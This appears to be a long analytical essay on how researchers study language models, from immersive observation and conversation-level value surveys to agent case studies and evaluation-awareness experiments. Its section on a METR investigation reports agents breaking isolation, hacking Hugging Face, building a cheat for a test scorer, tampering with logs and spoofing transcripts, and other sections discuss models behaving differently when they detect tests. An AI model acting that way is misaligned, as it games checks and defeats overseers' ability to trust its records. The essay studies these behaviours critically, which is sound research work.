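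This is good evidence that the models' output was unstable, but weaker evidence about what they had learned. The samples came from many different contexts, and a model might have a stable skill that only some contexts bring out. Nostalgebraist found something like this when testing knowledge of American presidents. OpenAI researchers had reported that small models answered "George Washington" whichever president they were asked about. Nostalgebraist instead gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates in office and checked how highly they ranked each name just before it appeared. The smaller models often had the right name among their ten likeliest predictions, even when it was not first. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only a few dozen names are likely once the text is clearly a list of presidents.

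Recent models seem steadier, at least when the wording stays the same, judging by the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues ran repeatedly.

### A forecast from 2021

In July 2021, nostalgebraist used this experience to predict that larger language models would have a large impact but be banal. The larger models would be more reliable at what small models could already do, but would not gain fundamentally new strengths or be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. Text that sounded like abstract reasoning would become easier to get, but it would achieve little.

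In reply, janus argued that steady improvement can produce sudden new abilities, because many tasks require many correct steps in a row, so small errors compound. On a task with 100 steps, raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from almost zero to 37%. Nostalgebraist had not considered this argument and accepted that it applied when accuracy per step was in that range, but objected that ordinary writing also takes many steps and had improved smoothly. Nostalgebraist suggested that this was because even small models usually choose an acceptable next word, and an odd choice does not always ruin the text.

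Results from 2026 contradict the prediction that reasoning would achieve little. GPT-6 Astra worked out ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, and an OpenAI model proved a well-known mathematical result.

It is harder to say whether these models are smart in a new way, because nostalgebraist did not specify what would count as a new way. GPT-3 could sometimes take a correct step of reasoning, so a model that takes a thousand correct steps in a row could have a new ability or the same one with far fewer errors. By janus's argument, the difference matters little in practice, since only the newer model can finish the task.

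The forecast was also about making models larger. Besides doing that, developers have trained recent models by reinforcement learning to reason in writing and have given them better harnesses. The 2026 results cannot show how much of the improvement came from size, so they are weaker evidence against the forecast as nostalgebraist stated it.

One of nostalgebraist's replies to janus may help explain why the extra training mattered. Nostalgebraist's own thinking seemed to involve a "babbler" that produces plausible sentences and a "critic" that rejects most of them. GPT-3 could not reject anything, because by the time it could have detected a bad argument, the argument was already part of the text it had to continue. Nostalgebraist doubted that such models would develop a critic internally. Reasoning models now do something similar in writing when they review their earlier steps, though the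 resemblance may be partly superficial, since much of what they write has little effect on their answers.

Nostalgebraist published the essay as an unfinished draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, and noted that they no longer fully endorsed some of its claims. One addition addressed the claim that abilities hardly ever appear suddenly as models grow. Nostalgebraist had not known about early results from BIG-Bench, a large set of tests for language models, which the project had presented in May. Performance improved smoothly on two of the four example tasks but jumped on the other two at around 100 billion parameters, far larger than any model the Tumblr bot had used.

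In another unfinished part of the essay, nostalgebraist planned to argue that people are most impressed by the first language model they see, and credit it with abilities that smaller models already had. The same bias could lead an experienced observer to underrate newer models. The smallest version of GPT-2 had amazed nostalgebraist, and no larger model, including GPT-3, had come close to doing so again.

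### Observers of chat assistants

ChatGPT attracted observers with other backgrounds. In *Toward a manifesto for the naturalistic analysis of large language models*, Benzon (2023) approached its output as someone who studies texts. He asked ChatGPT to interpret the film *Jaws* using the ideas of the French theorist René Girard, then to do the same with the film *A.I.* and the *Astro Boy* stories. He also observed how it built conversations, handled abstract concepts such as justice and charity, and responded to nonsense sentences.

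Benzon asked ChatGPT for variations on one or two basic story plots and recorded what changed and what stayed the same. For example, an observer could ask for a story about a princess and a dragon, then for the same story with an octopus as the heroine. If only the heroine changes, the model may simply be substituting words, but if the castle becomes a reef and the dragon a shark, the model must be adjusting the other elements to fit her. By describing such changes carefully, Benzon aimed to give researchers who examine the network something definite to look for. He also hoped to contribute to better benchmarks.

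Benzon wanted to find out whether ChatGPT could interpret *Jaws* using Girard's ideas at all, and it could. He did not expect new insights into the film. He pointed out that ChatGPT had not seen it and had to rely on commentary from the web, so its interpretation could have been largely recall. Asking it to interpret a newly written story would better test whether it could apply Girard's ideas itself.

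Larissa Schiavo made a broader case for such work in 2026, and *Naturalism in the study of LLMs* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes it at length. She recommends naturalistic observation, in which a researcher watches subjects in their natural environment and takes notes, as Jane Goodall did with chimpanzees. In her view, a good naturalist notices recurring patterns, names them, and passes questions on to people who design controlled tests or tools for examining the network. She presents this as one of several methods for studying AI alignment and the welfare of AI systems, and believes it has become more important now that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

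Much of what immersive observers do is not naturalistic by Schiavo's definition. Someone who branches a story in Loom or asks for a Girardian reading of *Jaws* is constantly intervening, and most users never do either. Researchers can learn more about ordinary behaviour from large collections of user conversations. Carrigan adds that models continually adapt to the person they are talking to. He thinks this makes the observer's influence a much greater problem than it is for an anthropologist who joins in the life of a community.

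In *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, Salamon (2026) gives an example of this difficulty. She noticed that short stories by her copies of Claude and Qwen were each about a character with skills that nobody around them needed, who longed to fit in better but did not expect to. This reminded her of language models' situation and helped persuade her that there is "somebody home" inside them, by which she means that each has a coherent character of its own, not necessarily that it is conscious.

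Salamon acknowledges that this may just be the kind of story these models usually write. She had also given the models custom prompts and many hours of introspective exercises before they wrote the stories, which could have steered them towards longing and self-examination. She recognised the same theme in a Claude story that someone else had prompted, which makes her own prompts a less likely cause, but she knew what she was looking for. A stronger test would collect stories from fresh conversations with neutral prompts, mix them with stories by people, and ask readers who do not know the hypothesis to describe the themes.

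A reader of Salamon's post raised a similar concern. Language models are easy to lead, and the reader suspected that people who immerse themselves in this work gradually come to find the output more meaningful than it is. The reader had little evidence for this, describing it as "n=1.5".

Another of Salamon's observations would be easy to test. During a written exercise on self-esteem, Qwen repeatedly expressed worry that it was "performing" and wrote phrases such as "I notice I notice I notice", which she interpreted as pain and frustration. She gave it a different exercise, meant to turn a dislike into a positive preference, and the repetition stopped. But language models often get stuck in loops, and any new material in the conversation might have ended this one. Salamon could return to the saved conversation and replace the second exercise with a recipe of the same length. If the loop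 still stopped, the exercise probably wasn't what ended it.

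## Behaviour in real use and in recognised tests

Millions of people ask language models questions that no researcher chose. The companies that run the models keep records of many of these conversations, and these records are better evidence of how models ordinarily behave than anything an individual observer can set up. But there are too many records for anyone to read, and most are private. One solution is to have a language model read them and give researchers only the totals.

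### Reading 700,000 conversations by machine

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used this method to find out which values Anthropic's Claude models express. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape a reply, such as "historical accuracy" or "healthy boundaries". The study had five main steps:

1. The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.
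2. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required. "What's the capital of France?" requires none, while "Should I become a vegetarian?" requires a lot. The researchers kept the more subjective conversations, which left 308,210.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the values in each conversation with labels of one to four words, and classified whether Claude had supported, reframed or resisted the user's own values.
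4. To protect privacy, the models left out personal details, and the system removed any label that came from only one or a few conversations. The researchers did not read the conversations themselves.
5. Software grouped the 3,307 different labels for Claude's values into a hierarchy, and the researchers edited the names of the groups.

Six people checked the method on conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the labels for Claude's values in all but one of 80 conversations, and the classification of how Claude responded in 90%. For the values, the reviewers thought of the labels they would have chosen and accepted the model's labels if they covered these well, even without an exact match. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often two reviewers would agree, so it is unclear how much these results depend on who did the reviewing.

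"Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the subjective conversations, which is unsurprising for an assistant. The links between values and tasks are more informative. To find them, the researchers compared how often a value and a task occurred together (O) with how often they would do so if they were unrelated (E). If p is the value's share of the total and q is the task's share, the measure is

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

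Suppose that, out of 10,000 conversations, 300 contain the value "healthy boundaries" and 200 are about relationships. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6 conversations. If they occur together in 40, r is 14.2, which is above the study's threshold of 4.33 for a significant result.

A high r is strong evidence that a link exists, but the link may be weak. With ten times as many conversations in the same proportions, r would be 45. Huang and colleagues overlook this when they say that "historical accuracy" is more strongly associated with controversial historical events (24.55) than "creative collaboration" is with science fiction (20.73). The first r may be higher just because that pair has more data.

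The study measures expressed values, which may differ from whatever produced the reply. In one published example, a user wants proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant describes both sides and recommends asking a scholar, and the labels include "epistemic humility" and "deference to expertise". These labels fit the reply, but an assistant that had only learned to avoid religious rulings would write the same thing. Reviewers had a similar difficulty with prayers that Claude wrote on request, where "religious devotion" clearly shaped the text but wasn't necessarily a value of Claude's.

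Such a large sample is useful because it contains rare behaviour. Huang and colleagues found undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", without having to predict them. Most of these values appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 in the sample. A test with 500 prompts would have only about a 5% chance of including one such case. The cases pointed to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and the researchers passed them on to Anthropic's safety teams.

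However, the privacy rules prevented the researchers from changing a sentence in a conversation and running it again, as janus does with saved conversations. By default, they couldn't even relate more than two properties of a conversation at once.

The study is also a poor guide to reasoning because it selected subjective conversations and excluded requests such as "Debug this function", where someone could check whether the model's reasoning had worked. Researchers could keep these requests and have a model label the strategy in each reply, much as Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 do with answers about grammars. The labels would still describe only the written reply, which may not reflect how the model that wrote it reached its answer. Many conversations would also have no known outcome, because users often leave without saying whether the advice was right.

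### Following one long task

An agent that works on a single problem for days leaves a record that a person can study from beginning to end. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two research papers that were not yet published, so the agents could not find or remember the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving a different kind of data from before.

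In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one question each. They had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments, and they had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. However, the agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing equipment and run hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, so the scores alone do not show that the agents were simply bad at research.

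The logs show that both agents stopped exploring too early. The persona agent set aside 42 hours to explore several methods but settled on one after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments. It had more than 100 hours left, but used them to argue that signals inside the model did not help detect changed data. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", since a few failed signals do not show that every signal will fail.

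Both agents also had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach.

These are records of what the agents did, so they don't depend on the agents' written reasoning being accurate. The reason the agents gave up on ideas so early is less clear. Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, while some members of their team think the agents got stuck on an early view. The logs fit both explanations. One test would be to give the same question to a fresh copy of the agent with no record of the failed attempts. If the copy found better approaches, the earlier work was probably holding the first agent back. The agents could have started such copies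 themselves but rarely did.

The set-up may explain part of the result. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to present failure as a finding. No human researcher tried the same questions in six days, and the original researchers had spent much longer on them. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Bias alone probably doesn't explain the low scores, though, because the AI reviewer found many of the same faults.

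Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Like the Claude agents, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. Both systems also managed their resources badly. The Claude agents had spent less than half of their model budget, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up all $3,000 in just over two days.

Before the experiments, the team asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered one question wrongly predicted that the agents would get caught in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. Recording expectations in advance makes it harder for researchers to claim that a case study confirmed what they had always thought.

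### Inferring a motive from agents' messages

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

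According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators inferred from the agents' messages and reasoning that the likely motive was to find out how the test's scorer worked.

One way to judge such an inference is to ask what each motive would lead the agents to do. We would expect agents that wanted the answers to look for solutions and submit them once they had them, agents that wanted to understand the scorer to ask what it accepts and try things out on it, and agents that wanted to harm Hugging Face to also do things unrelated to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days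 trying to get the scorer to accept cheats. This best fits wanting to understand the scorer, since the agents already had something to submit but did not know whether it would pass.

The messages agents send each other are in one respect better evidence than an agent's later explanation, because the agents used them to coordinate. If one agent proposes a plan and others carry it out, the message affected what they did. It may still be a poor account of why the first agent proposed the plan, just as a chain of thought can leave out what determined an answer.

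Greenblatt reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore have to check transcripts against records that the agents could not alter. The agents may also have had different motives. About 500 of them did not join the attack, and some that did may have been following other agents' messages without any interest in the scorer.

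METR wants investigations to go further. The Decoder reports that a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects this could take weeks or months. Investigators cannot answer the second question from the original records, which cover only what happened. OpenAI could in principle restore some of the agents to an earlier point and change what they read next, but this is much harder with 1,200 agents writing to each other than with one saved conversation.

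### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting differently

The agents in this incident were taking a test and evidently knew that their work would be scored. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or a resulting change in its behaviour. Researchers need to measure detection, mention and behaviour change separately, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it, mention it without acting differently, or act differently because of the test's wording without detecting that it is a test.

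An invented example shows how detection and behaviour combine. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests when it classes a conversation as real, but only 2% when it classes it as a test. It recognises half of all tests and mistakes a quarter of real conversations for tests. If the requests are otherwise alike, it will comply with 11% of them in tests and 15.5% in real use. In general,

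gap = (share of tests it classes as tests − share of real conversations it classes as tests) × (compliance when it classes a conversation as real − compliance when it classes it as a test)

The gap here is 25% × 18 points = 4.5 points. If either factor is zero, there is no gap. How often the model mentions being tested does not affect the gap.

A model's recognition of a test is easiest to observe when its reasoning mentions being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. The model may have become better at recognising tests, or it may have begun to write down what it could already recognise. The rise alone does not show that the model behaved differently when it mentioned being tested.

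#### What gives a test away

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) showed 500 chat transcripts to 37 open-weight models and asked whether each transcript came from a test. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

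Training a base model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised its score by about 0.07. Turning on a reasoning mode made no reliable difference.

Much of this ability was sensitivity to format. Tests tend to use multiple-choice options and formal instructions, so a model can score well by treating anything in that style as a test. Nayan and colleagues therefore used 5,733 prompts that included test questions in casual wording and real requests in the style of a benchmark. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

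In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their decisions. Another model then sorted the explanations by the kind of cue they mentioned. The table combines the paper's categories into two groups. The rows don't add up to 100% because some explanations fitted neither.

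| Model | Format or artificial-looking content | Known benchmark or inferred purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 69.5% | 16.0% |

The larger models mentioned context much more often, but they might have been using the same superficial cues as the small ones and explaining them better. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge this, and they measured how much each piece of a prompt influenced the two Phi-3 models' decisions. 5% of the pieces accounted for about 70% of the influence in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. This suggests that the larger model used more of the text, but doesn't show that it understood the purpose of the test.

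The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because a larger model could use different cues from a smaller one without being much better at telling tests from real conversations. In both studies, though, the researchers asked the models directly whether a text came from a test. A model that can answer this question may never consider it in ordinary use.

A model's activations can also contain information that the model fails to use in its answers. When Nayan and colleagues reworded another set of questions, Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe of its activations could still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.98.

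#### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests without an introduction, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Models that were careful only during tests should not have complied less when told that the situation was real. Perhaps either introduction makes the request seem more serious.

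Calling a situation hypothetical hardly changed average compliance across all the models, but it had a large effect on a few, raising Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points. People often ask real questions in hypothetical form, so a hypothetical situation isn't necessarily a test.

In a further experiment, researchers found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separated test prompts from real ones, then shifted the activations along it. Shifting them towards "test" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and shifting them towards "real" lowered it by the same amount, while random changes had no such effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but a model that behaves well only when tested should show the opposite effect. The direction may represent something broader, such as whether a situation has real consequences.

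Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results can overstate how safe a model is. That is possible, but their results don't establish that recognising a test makes models behave more safely. The models that were best at recognising tests were the least affected by changes in how a harmful request was introduced. This was the only significant correlation among the 15 between the study's measures, so a model's score on one kind of evaluation awareness is a poor predictor of its scores on most of the others.

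For tests of reasoning, it matters more whether a model solves more problems when it recognises a test. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, handled the same tasks when they were worded like an exam and like an everyday request. The arithmetic tasks had 50 runs in each condition, and the model used either medium or high reasoning effort.

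| Effect of exam wording on arithmetic | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning | +363 characters | +296 characters |
| Correct answers | +2 points | +12 points |
| Replies with only the answer | −42 points | −40 points |

The 12-point gain amounts to 6 answers out of 50, which could be luck. In a similar experiment where the exam version had instructions in Urdu, the model got 2 more answers right out of 24 at medium effort and 3 fewer at high effort. When the model repaired code at high effort, exam wording raised the rate at which it followed the required layout by 26 points, but the repairs were no more likely to pass the checks.

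The larger effects have a simpler explanation than awareness. The exam version also asked the model to show its steps, while the everyday version asked only for the answer, so a model that followed its instructions would write more in the first case whether or not it recognised a test. To separate the two influences, researchers would need all four combinations:

| | "Show your steps" | "Give only the answer" |
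|---|---|---|
| Exam wording | Tested | Not tested |
| Everyday wording | Not tested | Tested |

If reasoning length depended on the column, not the row, the instruction would explain the difference. Ahmed and colleagues' results are a useful warning that changing the wording can alter how an answer looks without improving it, but they are weak evidence that the model knew it was being tested.

### Why a realistic test is hard to build

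Real conversations don't have the cues that let a model recognise a test, but they rarely have a known right answer or a fair comparison. If a company finds that its model makes more mistakes in long conversations than in short ones, the length may confuse the model, or people with harder problems may need more messages. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving the model the same problem at different points in a conversation, but that would be a test again, and the model might recognise it.

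The features that make a test easy to score also tend to make it recognisable as a test. For example, a question about the chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards is easy to mark because it has a definite answer and four lettered options. Singh and Chaudhary's materials include a version in which someone adding the question to a tutoring app wants to check the solution. This makes the request look like ordinary work, but the answer is still one quarter.

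The researchers tried similar rewriting on 200 prompts that models had confidently classified as tests. On average, the models changed their classification for 48.2% of the prompts, or 70.6% when the researchers also altered the models' activations. These figures measure how the models classified the prompts, not how they carried out the tasks. The second result is also less informative about the ordinary model, because nobody uses it with altered activations.

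Hiding a test can also lower the result, because an agent that thinks it is writing informal notes, for example, might do worse without being any less able. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that reviewers would judge the papers by NeurIPS standards, partly to prevent such misunderstandings and partly because capable models are increasingly likely to work this out anyway. Telling the agents probably did little harm in that study, because the main failures occurred even though they knew what the reviewers wanted. It would be a much more serious problem in a test of whether an agent behaves honestly when it believes nobody is checking.

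When secrecy matters, researchers can at least mix the test items with real requests and measure how well the model tells them apart. If it classes both as tests equally often, recognition cannot explain a difference in behaviour. But researchers should also check the model's activations, since those of Gemma2-9B-Instruct still distinguished tests from real requests when its answers no longer did.

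## The arguments for and against immersive observation

Immersive observation can reveal behaviour that no test designer had in mind, but it can also convince an observer of things that are not there. People who study animals have argued about this trade-off since the nineteenth century, and have made serious mistakes both by trusting such observation too much and by trusting it too little.

### The same dispute about animals

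An essay in the magazine Asterisk draws lessons for AI from this history. In 1882, George Romanes, a friend of Charles Darwin's, published *Animal Intelligence*, which described scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that sought revenge after a failed hunt. Stories like these mix what the animal did with a motive the writer supplied, so a reader who doubts the motive has no separate account of the behaviour to consult.

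Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to add, subtract and tell the time, tapping out his answers with a hoof. An investigation showed that he was reading the face and body of whoever asked the question. His owner was apparently sincere and unaware of the cues, so honesty did not prevent the mistake. Counting correct answers would not have revealed the cues either, because Hans's answers were correct. One way to detect such cues is to use a questioner who doesn't know the answers.

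In 1913, the psychologist John Watson called on his field to stop discussing consciousness and study only observable, measurable behaviour. This movement, behaviourism, produced careful experiments. B. F. Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938) describes dozens of them, mostly with rats that pressed levers for food. Skinner expected rats and humans to differ only in complexity and in language, but experiments on rats pressing levers could not test that.

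In 1960, Jane Goodall first saw chimpanzees in Tanzania use sticks to get termites out of their mounds. Darwin's contemporaries had accepted that apes use tools, but scientists had since come to think that only humans do. Many critics called Goodall sentimental. Researchers now accept her finding and have described tool use in elephants, dolphins, crabs and birds. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists observed animals in the wild much more and developed better laboratory techniques, which let them test explanations of what they had seen.

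Asterisk's history favours the observers because it mostly gives examples of animals that turned out to be cleverer than scientists had thought, and a list of claims of animal intelligence that did not hold up would favour the behaviourists. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Shared ancestry is a reason to expect chimpanzees to resemble people, but the main reason to expect language models to do so is that they learned from human writing.

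### What observation can find

#### Behaviour that nobody specified

The most common argument for immersion runs as follows:

1. A fixed test records only what its designers chose to score.
2. Models do some things that no designer has thought of.
3. An observer who reads widely without a scoring key can notice some of these things.
4. Observation therefore finds behaviour that fixed tests miss.

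The first premise holds even for very large tests. BIG-Bench contains more than 200 tasks from many contributors. *Human tests for machine models* (2026), an anthropological study of the project's online records, examines how the contributors based their tasks on lay ideas of language, cognition and intelligence. By using the base version of GPT-4, janus found that the model could name the author of an unsigned comment, an ability that no test of arithmetic or translation would have revealed.

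However, a program can also search for the unexpected. Huang and colleagues had a model label values in over 300,000 conversations, far more than a person could read, and it found rare values that they had not predicted. But they first had to tell the model to look for values. Someone always has to decide what kind of thing to label, and ideas for that can come from close reading, user complaints, or accidents.

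#### How much an observer has to read

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of samples, and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that occurs once in 200 samples, this gives:

| Samples read | Chance of seeing it at least once | Average number of occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 63% | 1 |
| 600 | 95% | 3 |

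Someone who tries a model for an afternoon and reads 20 samples will probably miss a rare behaviour and conclude that the model never does it. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 2,000 samples, even an observer who reads 600 will see no instance of it about three times out of four.

This is a good reason to read many transcripts, but an example found by searching doesn't show how common the behaviour is. An observer who reads until something striking appears will end up with one example whether the rate is 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000, and the transcript may look the same in either case. If the observer also adjusts the prompts to make the behaviour more likely, even the number of samples read is a poor guide to how often it ordinarily occurs.

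Several independent reports of a behaviour don't show that it is common. Suppose 1,000 people each read 100 samples, and the behaviour occurs in one sample in 10,000. About ten of them will see it, and if all ten post their transcripts, the behaviour will look common.

Keeping count helps, but an observer who stops at the first example tends to overestimate the rate. If the true rate is 1 in 200, half of such observers will stop by the 139th sample and report a rate of at least 1 in 139. To estimate the rate properly, the observer should choose a sample size, generate a new set of that size, and count only the occurrences in that set.

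#### Tests made for people

Other primates are excellent at recognising each other's faces. The primatologist Frans de Waal describes how scientists once believed that humans were far better at identifying faces, when they had mostly tested the other primates on human faces. He asked a pioneer of the field why they had used human faces, and was told that humans look so different from one another that a primate that could not tell them apart would surely also fail with its own kind.

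Asterisk gives two similar cases. Gibbons ignored tools lying on the ground because their hands, which are suited to swinging through trees, are bad for picking things up. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants at first failed a mirror self-recognition test because the mirrors were too small.

A subject can fail a test because of the test's form. People tend to design tests in forms that suit people, so a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Someone who has worked with the model for a long time is more likely to see what went wrong. For example, GPT-3 often failed math word problems until users added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which led it to write down intermediate results that it could then use. Both academics and amateurs playing with early models discovered versions of this technique.

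A test made for people can also make a model look better than it is. Hagendorff and colleagues cite several studies in which earlier models often showed human-like biases in judgement and the newest models of the time mostly did not. They suggest that problems meant to be hard for people may no longer challenge the models, and that the problems may have leaked into the training data.

A sceptic could object that this argument excuses every failure, since a model's admirers can always blame the test. But de Waal's complaint led to a testable prediction, that primates would do well with faces of their own species. Anyone who makes the same complaint about a model should say in advance which version of the test the model would pass. The gibbon case also supports better tests as much as it supports observation, because researchers needed a second test to show that gibbons could use the tools.

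#### Behaviour that depends on context

Hagendorff and colleagues also cite evidence that models, like people, reason more accurately about familiar and believable situations than about strange or abstract ones. A fixed test covers only a few contexts, so if a model's reasoning depends on context, the result may not hold in others. An observer who works with the model in many contexts is more likely to notice how its reasoning differs between them.

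Suppose there are ten kinds of context. In one of them, a model makes a certain mistake in 1 of every 20 samples, and in the other nine it never does. The overall rate is again 1 in 200. An observer who reads 60 samples from each kind of context has a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. A test that takes all 600 samples from one kind, chosen at random, has only a 10% chance of finding it.

This calculation supports variety rather than immersion. A test designer could also use ten kinds of context, and might cover them more evenly than an observer who follows personal interests. Long observation in one setting can mislead just as a narrow test can. The idea of the "alpha wolf" came from captive wolves, which form dominance hierarchies. L. David Mech, who studied wild wolves for decades and helped spread the idea, later rejected it because wild packs did not have these hierarchies.

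The argument still has some force, because a designer needs to know which differences between contexts matter before drawing up a list of ten, and working with a model is an easy way to find out.

#### Findings that an observer can rerun

An observer can restore a saved conversation and vary it, as long as the model has not changed. This makes a chance finding about a model much easier to test by experiment than one about an animal, which may remember earlier trials.

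This also makes it tempting to try variations until one seems to work. Suppose an observer tries 20 variations that have no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of producing a convincing difference by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeating the promising variation on new samples guards against this, because a variation with no real effect has only a 5% chance of producing a convincing difference again.

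### What observation can get wrong

#### Selective memory and reporting

Observers remember striking outputs better than dull ones and are more likely to publish them. Readers see only what observers publish, so they tend to overestimate how common striking behaviour is. Asterisk describes similar pressures in animal research. Scientists are more likely to study an animal if they already believe it can do interesting things, publishers prefer reports of surprising abilities, and few people share videos of animals failing tests such as the mirror test.

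Defenders of observation can reply that people report test results selectively too. Companies choose which scores to announce, and many reports of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% compared it with a score from a different harness. But a test has a known number of items, so a reader can work out how many the model failed. Readers of a collection of transcripts can't do this unless the observer kept a record of the ones left out. Selective reporting is therefore a strong objection to using anecdotes to estimate how common something is, but a weak objection to using them to show that it happens.

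#### Human motives in fluent text

People readily see intentions in anything that uses language well. Models use language well because developers train them on human writing, whatever computation produces the text. So an observer's impression that a text expresses longing or fear is weak evidence that the model has any such state.

Even very simple programs can have this effect, which researchers named after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to imitate a psychoanalyst. Knowing about the effect doesn't necessarily prevent it. In a reply to *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, a reader describes deliberately trying to become too attached to a model. The reader gave it a name and an anime face, knowing that artists design such faces to look cute, and talked to it every day. After about a week, the reader was convinced that something about it was "in some way real".

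The behaviourists would ban psychological words altogether, but these words are sometimes useful for prediction. Asterisk describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its other answers about the tower changed to match. For example, it recommended the tower to visitors to Italy, but it did not place the rest of Paris there. Saying that the model "believed" the tower was in Rome is a short way to predict all these answers, even if the model's state differs from a human belief in other respects.

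By contrast, "revenge" gave Romanes's readers little idea of what the fox would do next. A psychological word is worth using if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Salamon's claim that models do better work after small expressions of appreciation meets this standard, because a researcher could test it by giving a model 200 tasks with a word of thanks and the same 200 without.

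#### Prompts that lead the model

The argument about leading prompts has three steps:

1. A model fits its reply to the text that came before.
2. In a long conversation, the observer wrote much of that text and had a theory in mind while writing it.
3. The replies will therefore tend to support the theory, whether or not it is true.

Janus accepts that observers influence the models they study, and told Asterisk that an observer's narrative about what a model is will carry into everything they write, and "this will infect the model". Users may get behaviour that matches their beliefs, such as simple behaviour if they think models are simple, or replies that seem conscious if they think models are conscious. The horse Clever Hans responded to cues that his questioners didn't know they were giving. Models may be even more responsive, because developers train them to work out what users want.

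Sometimes the leading is deliberate. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist describes using a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) to push Claude Opus 4 heavily towards a deceptive character. The model played the part very well. Nostalgebraist found this unsurprising, since it had learned what such a character would be like from people's writing about misaligned AI. Someone who saw only the replies might have mistaken them for evidence of Claude's own motives.

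Unintended leading is harder to spot. Salamon asked several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to do an introspective exercise. The response she found by far the deepest came from a conversation in which she had first asked what would help the model feel safe and then answered its questions. She compared the change to a person relaxing. But an intimate opening makes an intimate reply more likely, even if nothing in the model corresponds to relaxing. Another reader of her post was reminded of attempts to teach gorillas sign language, which the reader said involved a lot of leading and didn't replicate.

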